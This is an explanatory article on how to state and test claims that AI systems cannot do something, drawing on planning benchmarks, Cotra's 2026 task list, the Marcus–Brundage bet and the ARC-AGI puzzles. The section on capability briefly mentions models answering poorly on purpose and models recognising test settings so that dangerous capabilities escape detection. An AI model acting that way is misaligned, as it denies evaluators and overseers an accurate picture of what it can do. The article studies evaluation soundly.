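# What current AI systems still cannot do, and how such a claim can be stated and tested

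## What it means to say that an AI system cannot do something

Capability evaluation is the part of AI research that measures what AI systems can and cannot do. Developers and regulators use its results to judge whether a system is safe to release, and firms use them to judge whether a system could take over a particular task. Most of these systems today are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large collections of text and write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

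The abilities of these models are uneven, which makes general statements about them hard to assess. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes performance as "jagged", with leading systems answering expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggling to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. People can therefore find examples both for and against a general claim such as "AI can reason". A claim of inability becomes testable once it names the task, the conditions, the criterion of success and the systems it covers. A claim with those parts is a *specified gap*.

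### Turning "AI cannot plan" into a specified gap

Planning is a useful example because researchers made the claim forcefully, tested it, and retested it on newer models. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that LLMs cannot plan or check their own plans without outside help.

This claim can't be tested until "plan" is defined. Kambhampati and colleagues used the word as the field of automated planning does, to mean finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, where every action must be legal when it is taken. They did not deny that a chatbot can readily produce a sensible outline for a wedding. The field's standard toy problem is Blocksworld, in which the planner moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. Other researchers use the word differently. In *PlanBench-XL*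 (2026), planning means finding a way through a very large set of software tools, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 77% accuracy. That figure does not directly measure how well the model would do on Blocksworld.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the elements that recur in existing evaluations, including the exact system, its tools, its token limits, the prompt and the baseline for comparison. A claim of inability needs the same details, because each of them can change the result. For example, when Kambhampati and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 600 Blocksworld problems, it solved 23% with a worked example in the prompt and 40% without one. A model allowed to run code could write a search program to find the plan, and the test would then no longer measure whether the model can plan by itself.

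What an AI system can do also depends on its harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a task. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave four models planning tasks in plain language. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when the models wrote out a whole plan in advance, but none solved more than 40% when they acted step by step through a set of tools. Acting step by step is in principle no harder, since an agent with enough budget could work out the entire plan first and then carry it out. In practice, the agents mostly acted without looking at the current state, and a single illegal action ended the run. Quoting only the 40% figure would therefore understate what these models could do. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, also lists harness failures among the reasons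 why whole systems fall short of what their models can do in a single step.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, specified most of the remaining details. They generated 360 new tasks of eight types, wrote them in the formal language that planning researchers use, and allowed each model one attempt without tools. A separate program checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, however long. Each model had its provider's default inference budget (the number of tokens or amount of computation allowed per attempt). On some tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens, so a higher limit might have changed some results. The claim should also state the number of attempts, because succeeding at least once in *k* attempts (pass@k) is very different from succeeding in all *k* (pass^k).

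Their results show why a claim must name its systems and carry a date:

| System | Tasks solved out of 360 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 205 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planning program in the test | 234 |

Under these conditions, "cannot plan" is true of GPT-3.5 and false of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even a recent paper may not show what current systems can do. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues published in October 2026, but their models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model that was already old, and their scores do not establish what the strongest agents of that month could do.

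When people claim that an AI system cannot do something, the part they most often take for granted is the comparison with humans. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a study in which 50 people each attempted one Blocksworld problem, with a bonus for a valid plan. Thirty-nine (78%) succeeded, but a reader who hears that AI fails at stacking blocks probably imagines a human score close to 100%.

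One gap remains even in the newest models, though it is much narrower than slogans about what AI cannot do. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, asked seven models for the shortest solution to 4×4 sliding puzzles, in which numbered tiles move into one empty space. Each move brings one tile at most one step closer to its place, so a solution needs at least as many moves as the tiles' distances added together. The study used only boards with a known solution of exactly that length, which proves that no shorter one exists. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 each reached the goal in all 960 attempts, but found a shortest solution in 26.7%, 24.0% and 10.1% of them, respectively.

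The vague claim is now roughly that, as of October 2026, Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, with no tools and one response per attempt, find a shortest solution in fewer than 90% of attempts on 4×4 sliding puzzles that need between 10 and 40 moves. Whoever makes the claim has to choose the threshold, here 90%. A single well-run experiment could refute this version. It is still incomplete, because Cheng and Ling report no human comparison and do not state how much reasoning each model could do before it answered.

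### Capability, and the trouble with "trying"

A test records what a system did on particular occasions, but saying that the system cannot do something is also a claim about what it would do on other occasions and under better conditions. Linguists and cognitive scientists call what a system does its performance and what it could do its competence. For example, a fluent speaker who stumbles over her words when tired performs badly but has not lost her competence.

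According to the conditional analysis of ability, a long-standing view in philosophy, a person can do something if she would succeed were she to try. Adapted to AI, this means that a model has a capability if there is some set of conditions (a prompt, a set of tools, a way of sampling its answers) under which it reliably succeeds, over many varied instances of the task, whenever it tries. Requiring reliability rules out lucky guesses. Because other conditions might work, failure with one bad prompt does not show that the model lacks the capability. The requirement that the model try excludes cases in which it was doing something else, such as refusing the request or repeating a memorised answer.

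It is unclear what would count as trying for a model, since no one can simply look up its intention. One substitute is to test its behaviour. If a model is really working on the task, its answer should change when a relevant detail changes and stay the same when an irrelevant one does. In Blocksworld, for example, changing the goal should change the plan, while renaming the blocks and actions should change only the names in the plan.

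Researchers have tested whether models can still solve planning problems when the names in them are changed. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 Blocksworld problems with the usual names and one with misleading names. Kambhampati and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was retrieving approximate plans from its training text. Corrêa and colleagues later replaced all the names in their tasks with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 245 solved tasks to 231, and GPT-5 from 205 to 152. Gemini's small fall is good evidence that it was working from the structure of the problem. A large fall is harder to interpret, because ordinary names carry useful hints and a person would also struggle to plan using actions with nonsense names.

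The behavioural test has other limits. In translation, for instance, almost any change to the input is relevant. A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, discusses a philosophical difficulty called the Lehrer-Chisholm objection. Someone terrified of blood might bandage a wound perfectly well if she tried, yet be unable to try. Similarly, a model might be trained so thoroughly that it refused a request under every possible prompt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it is doubtful that we should then say it can.

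A *capability* is what a system would reliably succeed at, under stated conditions, if someone set it to do the task. This definition is practical because the tester controls what task the system is set. But a refusal or a deliberately poor answer can look like inability, so the tester has to rule those out separately.

### What a reported failure can mean

Several quite different findings may stand behind the statement that a system failed.

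| Finding | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Untested | Nobody has made an adequate attempt | Nobody has ever asked the new neighbour to drive a lorry |
| Under-elicited | The system has the ability, but the test did not bring it out | A witness remembers the number plate only when the officer asks the right question |
| Unreliable | The system succeeds on some attempts but not consistently | An amateur sinks four free throws in ten |
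| Failed under stated conditions | The system did not succeed in a serious attempt that others could repeat | A healthy runner misses the four-minute mile in all ten races of a season |
| Ruled out by argument | No system of that kind could succeed | No kitchen scale, however precise, can tell apart two coins of equal weight |

A single wrong answer does not establish any of the last three. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists chance variation, ambiguous wording and scoring software misreading the answer as possible causes. It treats capability as a stable pattern across many similar items.

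*Elicitation* is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 23% to 40% illustrates under-elicitation, at least for the problems it solved only with the second prompt. The weakest point in a claim that a model cannot do something is often how hard the testers tried to elicit the ability.

The boundary between "unreliable" and "cannot" depends on a threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines *P* as the probability that a model solves a given problem within a given computing budget. If *P* is below some tiny value ε, success is practically impossible for that model. If *P* is at least δ, a level that the researcher chooses, the model solves the problem reliably. Results are unstable when *P* falls between ε and δ. In the sliding puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached the goal in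 83.5% of its attempts, averaged over all the boards, so it "can" solve such puzzles if δ is 80% but "cannot" if δ is 90%. The distinction is clearer for shortest solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol found none in 960 attempts, which is a failure under stated conditions, while Astra's success rate of 26.7% makes it unreliable. However, Cheng and Ling used a single prompt, so both results may partly reflect under-elicitation. Even a long run of failures only puts an upper bound on the chance of success.

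An argument about all systems of a kind would be much stronger than any of these tests, if it held. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that an LLM takes a constant time to produce each token, whereas some logical questions need far more work than others, and some have no upper limit on the work, so a system that answers hard and easy questions equally fast cannot be reasoning its way to the answer. This may well be right about a model that must answer at once, but it does not cover models that write out intermediate steps, which a footnote sets aside on the ground that this changes the original prompt. The strongest planners of 2025 and 2026, which later did well, write out such steps, and they write more when the problem is harder. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens when the names were random strings.

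High cost, lack of permission and lack of deployment are also often mistaken for inability. A system may be too expensive to use. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, conventional planners typically needed seconds on one processor core, while the LLMs required large clusters of specialised chips. That is a strong reason not to plan deliveries with an LLM, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still produced valid plans. A system may also lack permission, for example because the law requires a human signature or a developer has blocked a type of request. Or a company may not yet have put the system to use. Each of these obstacles can disappear quickly without any change in the model.

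### Why a high score and a low score can both mislead

Most evidence about capability comes from benchmarks. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems on equal terms. The tasks are usually *proxy tasks*, which stand for a broader ability that no one can measure directly. For example, Blocksworld uses problems about stacking blocks as a proxy for planning. A perfect score on these problems would not show that a model could schedule the construction of a hospital.

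A high score may also reflect memory. Corrêa and colleagues wrote new tasks to guard against this, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it still recognised four of the eight puzzle types after all the names had been replaced with random strings. Similar problems in its training data may partly explain its success on those four. But on the four types it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than in the ordinary version, so recall explains at most part of the result.

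Low scores also need careful interpretation. GPT-5 scored 205 out of 360 (57%) on a set of very hard tasks, and the best conventional planner in the test, a competition winner, scored 65%. Without that comparison, a reader would wrongly conclude that GPT-5 had done badly. A faulty scoring program or a poorly designed test harness can also lower a score, and the score alone doesn't show whether this has happened.

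A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. These systems may still differ, and they may still lack much of the ability that the benchmark was meant to measure. For example, Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 all completed 100% of the sliding puzzles, but on average they used 8.3, 9.7 and 13.0 more moves than necessary, so a stricter measure on the same boards could still rank them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that transcripts from saturated benchmarks also contain information about capability, which in some fields is found in the model's reasoning and its use of tools. Researchers can also make the tasks harder. PlanBench, an older planning benchmark, had Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks, and Corrêa and colleagues used up to 477.

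## Ten tasks that Ajeya Cotra named in advance for 2026

In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence on 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra listed ten tasks that she was fairly sure no AI system could yet do. Cotra forecasts AI progress and now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Her list has an easier and a harder task in each of five fields. She gave each easier task about an 80% chance of becoming possible by the end of the year and each harder one about 20%, so she expected AI systems to manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones.

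Cotra scored the list early, on 13 August, again on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Field | Task | Her odds | Her scoring on 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon or a similarly hard video game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with a generic harness and no special training | 80% | Met |
| Game play | Win Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player, without having trained on guides to the game | 20% | Not met |
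| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests: date, invitations, replies, food, cake and decorations, within a budget | 80% | Unclear |
| Logistics | Organise a typical wedding with 100 guests: venue, caterers, photographers, replies, seating and toasts | 20% | Clearly not met |
| Video | From a one-paragraph prompt, make a four-minute video with two characters, a fairly coherent plot and no glaring visual errors | 80% | Not met, but very close |
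| Video | From a one-paragraph prompt, make a film of over ten minutes that Cotra could not easily tell from a festival short | 20% | Not met, but possible by the end of the year |
| Game design | From a one-paragraph prompt, make a visual novel (a simple choose-your-own-adventure game) with two hours of play, as good as the worst that find buyers | 80% | Probably met |
| Game design | From a one-paragraph prompt, make a ten-hour text adventure that Cotra considers as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, or a visual novel she considers decidedly better than *Long Live the Queen* | 20% | Clearly not met |
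| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Met |
| Mathematics | From scratch, write a paper that a top venue in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish | 20% | Ambiguous, though "beaten in spirit" |

Cotra does not appear to have published a later scoring, and the forecasts run through 31 December. In August she thought AI systems were reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

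### Pokémon

The Pokémon task was once a well-demonstrated gap. David Hershey of Anthropic runs Claude Plays Pokémon, a livestream on which successive Claude models spent more than a year failing to finish Pokémon Red. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* recounts that Opus 4.6 reached the last cave, where the player has to push boulders onto floor switches, and stayed there for months. The attempt was public and certainly long enough, but the cause of the failure is less clear. The post says the model could not see the switches, but a reader who had followed the run replied that it could see them and mistook them for floor decoration.

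Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. A Gemini model may have met Cotra's conditions about two months earlier, when it finished a Pokémon game with a harness comparable to Claude's. Cotra also counts Fable 5, which completed a later version, FireRed, in June after about 50 hours of play.

Published step counts are a poor guide to how well these models play. Cotra reports about 112,000 steps over several months for Opus 4.7, but *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* gives the same figure for Opus 4.5 in a single building, so she has probably attributed it to the wrong model. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that in 2025 GPT-5 needed 6,470 steps and OpenAI's earlier o3 needed 18,184. A step is usually one turn of the harness, which can contain one button press or many. Hershey let Opus 4.7 send more presses per turn than its predecessors,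 which lowers the count even if the play is no better.

The FireRed result has a different problem. Anthropic announced on Fable 5's launch page that the model had won using only screenshots, but didn't give the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts. For *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze built a similar harness and let Fable 5 play 2,000 turns. It won the first gym badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. The logs also show that the model already knew parts of the game. Although the prompt told it not to rely on its memory of Pokémon, it wrote down which town to visit and what to collect there 141 turns before it received the parcel for that errand.

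Cotra had not said how to measure whether a model plays "at least as well as a typical ten year old". Fable 5 finished the game, as many children do, but it took 50 hours, about twice the time qingze gives for a human playthrough. Cotra prefers to compare computation. She estimates that a child's brain performs about 10^15 operations per second and that a frontier model uses perhaps 4 × 10^11 operations per token. By those figures, a child who plays for 25 hours uses as much computation as a model does in producing about 225 million tokens, and Cotra concludes that Claude learns the game more efficiently. However, the figure for the brain is a rough estimate, and the child, unlike Claude, has not read the walkthroughs. A reader commenting on *On getting unstuck* thought instead that Claude is worse at this sort of problem-solving than most small children.

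The task is met as Cotra worded it, because she asked for competent play and did not rule out prior knowledge. But she was most interested in whether an agent can learn a game by playing it, and Pokémon results are weak evidence about that.

### The birthday party and the wedding

Cotra marked the birthday party "unclear" because all the components seemed to exist but she had not seen anyone put them together. She had used two AI models, Fable and Sol, to help with the scoring. Fable's guess was that someone had already done it without publicising it. Sol's was that the task was probably still unmet, and she leaned towards that view. She added that an agent might manage a party only with more preparation and spending on computing than anyone would think worthwhile. She cites no attempt, successful or failed, so the task is untested.

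She is much more confident that AI cannot plan a wedding, but she cites no attempt there either. She infers the inability from not having heard of a wedding planned by AI. A working AI wedding planner would make money, so if one existed, she reasons, somebody would have used it and she would have heard about it.

How much we can infer from that silence depends on how likely the news would have been if the ability existed. If we start from her own 20% and assume that a capable system would have led to a publicly known wedding nine times out of ten, hearing of none lowers the probability to about 2%. It lowers it only to about 11% if a capable system would have done so half the time.

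There are good reasons to doubt the nine-in-ten figure. Weddings often take most of a year to plan, and Fable 5 had been available for about two months when Cotra scored the list in mid-August. Even if it could plan a wedding, the wedding could hardly have taken place by then. Couples may also be unwilling to trust even a capable agent with their wedding. A company that did use an agent would probably still have a person sign the contracts, so the wedding would not count as AI-planned from start to finish.

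Cotra also argues that agents' weaknesses in reliability and judgement would do real damage in a project of this size. That is plausible, but it is a prediction. The wedding task remains unmet and untested, so it does not demonstrate a gap as Opus 4.6's months in the cave did.

The party-organising task, at least, would be cheap to test. A researcher could give an agent an email account, a payment card with a spending limit and twenty real parties to organise, and give twenty similar parties to human organisers. The researcher would then count how many parties in each group went ahead without anyone else having to step in.

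### Where the wording failed

Slay the Spire 2, a single-player card game, is probably the best-supported gap on the list, although its criterion changed between the two posts. In January, the AI would get some time to learn the game, and the standard was the win rate of "a top player". In August, Cotra changed the standard to a top player who has been playing for 50 hours. That is much easier to match, because even a gifted player is still learning at that point.

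Neither version specifies a difficulty level, called Ascension in this game. Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, trained small networks that won 80.2% of games at Ascension 0 and 8.05% at Ascension 10. Cotra's conditions exclude these networks because they were trained for the game, but the gap between the two win rates shows that a win rate means little without a specified difficulty level.

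There is still fairly good evidence of a gap. Cotra cites a project whose agents, using a harness built for the game, won six of ten runs at Ascension 0 but none of 21 at Ascension 2. *AlphaDefect* (2026), a paper on another purpose-trained player, also reports results from SpireBench, which tested 20 language models on the original game at Ascension 20. The strongest models matched the average human player but remained far behind experts. Learning during play may be part of the difficulty. When Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on a board game, newer models started with higher scores than those of a year earlier but seemed no better at learning as they played.

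This criterion may also become outdated. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (ndwang, 2026) tested Claude on the game in March 2026, the month it came out. Newer models may have trained on guides to the game, in which case Cotra's rules require a similarly complicated game released later.

The mathematics paper also failed as a criterion, in this case because Cotra had mostly been thinking of the mathematics but her wording asked for a paper. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified them. Cotra was ready to call the task done until several people told her that agents could not explain their research well enough to write the paper. She now thinks that if the paper is required, the task might still be unmet at the end of the year.

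Cotra did not set a budget for any of the tasks. In a footnote she argued that this would rarely matter, because an AI system usually either can't do a task at any realistic price or can do it very cheaply. In doubtful cases, she would allow roughly what a person would charge for the same work. But her own remarks suggest that the party task might be possible only at an unreasonable price. Her rule is also hard to apply to Pokémon, since nobody pays a ten-year-old to play. The budget matters for that task, because qingze estimates very roughly that a complete FireRed run would cost in the low thousands of dollars.

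Several criteria also depend on Cotra's taste, so another person could run the same test and reach a different verdict. Cotra, who is "not a film buff", has to find the long film hard to tell from a festival entry, and she has to consider the harder game good enough. She delegated much of the scoring to Fable and Sol, and Fable at first marked the four-minute video task as done. When Cotra asked for the best examples, the models could find only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

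First impressions can mislead human judges too. In March a researcher at METR (2026) had Opus 4.6 build a version of Slay the Spire and found it mostly playable but somewhat broken. In July the same researcher looked more closely and found further problems that an experienced player might notice only after a while. A judge who tried a ten-hour game for twenty minutes could easily miss such problems.

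Cotra points out that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI systems. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offers some support for this from software engineering (SWE). It estimates that the length of task agents complete half the time is around 20 times longer for easily checked software work than on METR's standard set. Rapid progress through Cotra's list is therefore likely to overstate progress on work that is harder to define.

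### The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage

Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, published his own lists of tasks in 2023 and 2024 when he proposed bets about artificial general intelligence. On 30 December 2024 he drew on them for a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, gives the terms. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, in which case Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

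At those 10 to 1 odds, the bet is fair to Brundage only if he thinks he has about a 91% chance of winning. Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave Brundage a 17% chance. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's shorter-term forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

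The bet settles two matters that Cotra left open. It suggests a limit for each task of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. It also counts a task that is technically feasible even if nobody has tried it, for example because it would not be profitable. The judges therefore could not score the wedding as a failure merely because no such wedding had taken place. They would have to estimate what a serious attempt would achieve. The two men choose the judges together. The ten systems need not be identical, but they can't be ten completely separate ones. The bet excludes tasks that need physical action.

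The judges will base their decisions on the situation at the end of 2027, so no task has an official result yet. For each task, the table gives the relevant evidence or the issue likely to decide the result.

| Task | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about plot and motives | Open; the model must not have read reviews |
| Do the same for new novels, reading beyond the literal text | Open; forecasters on Metaculus gave a similar task 99% by 2030 |
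| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality | Open; an obvious invention means failure |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Doubtful, given Epoch AI's finding on learning during play |
| Write persuasive legal briefs | Open; one invented case means failure |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Doubtful; agents can do very long software tasks, but METR's researcher found hidden faults |
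| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Doubtful; Cotra still called AI agents' writing poor in August |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Make Nobel-calibre, paradigm-shifting discoveries with little or no human help | Open; the mathematical results fall short unless the judges find one paradigm-shifting |
| Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check | Open; the suggested test is 20 papers out of 20 |

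Brundage can lose at most two tasks and still win the bet, so AI systems must manage at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks even if they succeed at everything else. Those three have the vaguest criteria in the bet, and the outcome may well depend on what the judges think "calibre" means. The proof task became much more precise after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. A footnote now limits it to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries, or that need only a set amount of further reading.

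### A personal "impossibility list"

Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at the Wharton business school, recommends a simpler exercise that needs no odds or judges. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, he advises people and organisations to keep an "impossibility list" of things that their own experiments show AI definitely cannot do but can almost do, and to try the list again whenever a new model comes out. His example in July 2024 was writing a satisfying puzzle or mystery, which no AI could yet do.

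*Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes one such test, a small game that its author wrote in April 2026. The player collects three keys across ten rooms, one of which rotates when the player turns a crank elsewhere. An agent running Claude Opus 5 was the first to finish it. Because the author invented the game, a model is much less likely to have been trained on its solution than on Pokémon's. Anyone who keeps such a list should still repeat each task several times before crossing it off.

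## The ARC-AGI puzzles

Prior knowledge makes Pokémon a weak test of learning. The AI researcher François Chollet had described the general problem years earlier in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he argued that comparing AI systems with people at particular games does not measure intelligence. Skill depends heavily on prior knowledge and practice, so a developer with enough data can give a system almost any level of skill at a chosen task. The system may still be unable to do a task that its developer did not prepare it for.

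Chollet defined intelligence instead as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is roughly how much skill a system gains from a given amount of knowledge and experience, across a range of unfamiliar tasks. If two people start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after a month and the other after ten years, the first has acquired the skill far more efficiently. Chollet thought AI systems had plenty of skill but were poor at acquiring new skills from little experience. One can accept that claim without accepting his definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, treats such efficiency as one sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all of it.

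### A grid puzzle in words

To test his claim, Chollet made a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver then receives a new grid and has to produce its partner. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives the example of a rule that removes everything except the largest structure. Here is an invented puzzle with that rule.

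- In the first pair, a black grid contains a blue shape of nine cells, a red shape of four cells and a single green cell. Only the blue shape remains in the second grid. The rule could be "keep the largest shape", but it could also be "keep blue".
- In the second pair, the largest shape is red and a smaller one is blue. Only the red shape remains, so the rule is not about blue.
- In the third pair, there is one green shape of six cells and there are four red shapes of two cells each. Only the green shape remains, although the grid has more red cells than green ones. The rule is therefore not "keep the commonest colour".
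- The test grid contains a large yellow shape and several small ones. Yellow appeared in none of the examples, but a solver who has found the rule will keep the yellow shape and delete the rest.

The puzzle requires almost no knowledge beyond the idea that touching cells of the same colour form an object. Chollet limited all the puzzles to basic ideas like this, which people have from early childhood. Every puzzle also has its own rule, so a system can't succeed by memorising old solutions. People take about 30 seconds on average.

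### How the grid puzzles fell

The tests now belong to the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the foundation, recounts their history. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and similar programs dominated for the next three years. In 2024, teams reached 53.5% with systems that trained further on each puzzle's own examples before answering. Late that year, OpenAI's o1 and o3 did well by writing out long chains of reasoning. Language models that answer without such reasoning still did poorly in March 2026, so Chollet's doubts held for those models but not for the reasoning models that replaced them.

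ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average. At launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported 0% for models without reasoning and single-digit scores for reasoning models. The best entry in that year's competition reached 24%. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

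These scores do not show that the models had become efficient learners, because some of their skill may have come from additional training data. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers, then train the model on the reasoning that worked. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that something like this happened, intentionally or not. ARC puzzles encode each colour as a number. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, but the model correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it does not show how much the training raised its score.

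Researchers at Cognizant, a technology company, trained a very small model, with 75 million parameters, only on ARC data. Training and testing took just over four hours on one processor, and the model solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles with two attempts at each, but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. The company reported these results itself, but they suggest that a model can score well on ARC-AGI-1 without a general ability to learn.

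A better test would check whether a solver can use a rule in more than one way. Someone who understood the puzzle above could also pick out a wrong answer or make up a new example. *PotARCin* (2026) applies this approach to ARC-AGI-1 to test whether a model that produces the right grid has acquired a reusable skill.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one maze-like game, for instance, the player has to discover that some of the moving shapes are guards. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike the others and unlike existing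 video games.

The score measures how few actions a player needs. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the AI took, and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 10 gets full marks and one that takes 20 gets 25%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus. ARC Prize stops an attempt at five times the baseline, and an unfinished level scores nothing. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

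The best model at launch, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Partly completed games count toward the score, so this does not mean that it won one game in 200. The result was still very poor, because a model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, at human speed, would have scored 6.7%.

The claim that "humans can solve 100%" of the games follows from how ARC Prize selected them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished it. An average person would score below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

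The table compares early and recent results on all three tests. The recent scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the human scores for ARC-AGI-1 come from ARC Prize's technical report on its 2024 competition.

| Version | Early AI result | Best score by 20 November 2026 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20%, in 2020 | 98.5% | Two people scored 97% and 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Below 10% | 95.8% | At least two people solved each puzzle |
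| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.50% | 100.00% | At least two of ten people finished each game |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has the best recent score on all three, although several models share the 98.5%. Some other models do well on the grid puzzles but very badly at learning the games. For example, Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3 in November.

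The rise from 0.50% to 100.00% probably also reflects a change of harness. ARC Prize reports results from two harnesses, and the results page does not show which one produced each score.

### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize published both results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The usual summary is that Astra scored 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on the other. Those figures also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the full set:

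| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations (OpenAI calls this *compaction*) so the model can keep using them.

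OpenAI had argued in July that the official harness understated what its models could do. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, and concluded that tests should use them too. Astra's launch page quoted Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

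ARC Prize reasonably chose a plain harness because it wanted to compare models from different companies on equal terms and had seen how much a specially built harness could raise scores. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from researchers at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without that harness. The Duke team had developed its harness on a few public games, and its benefit did not carry over to every game.

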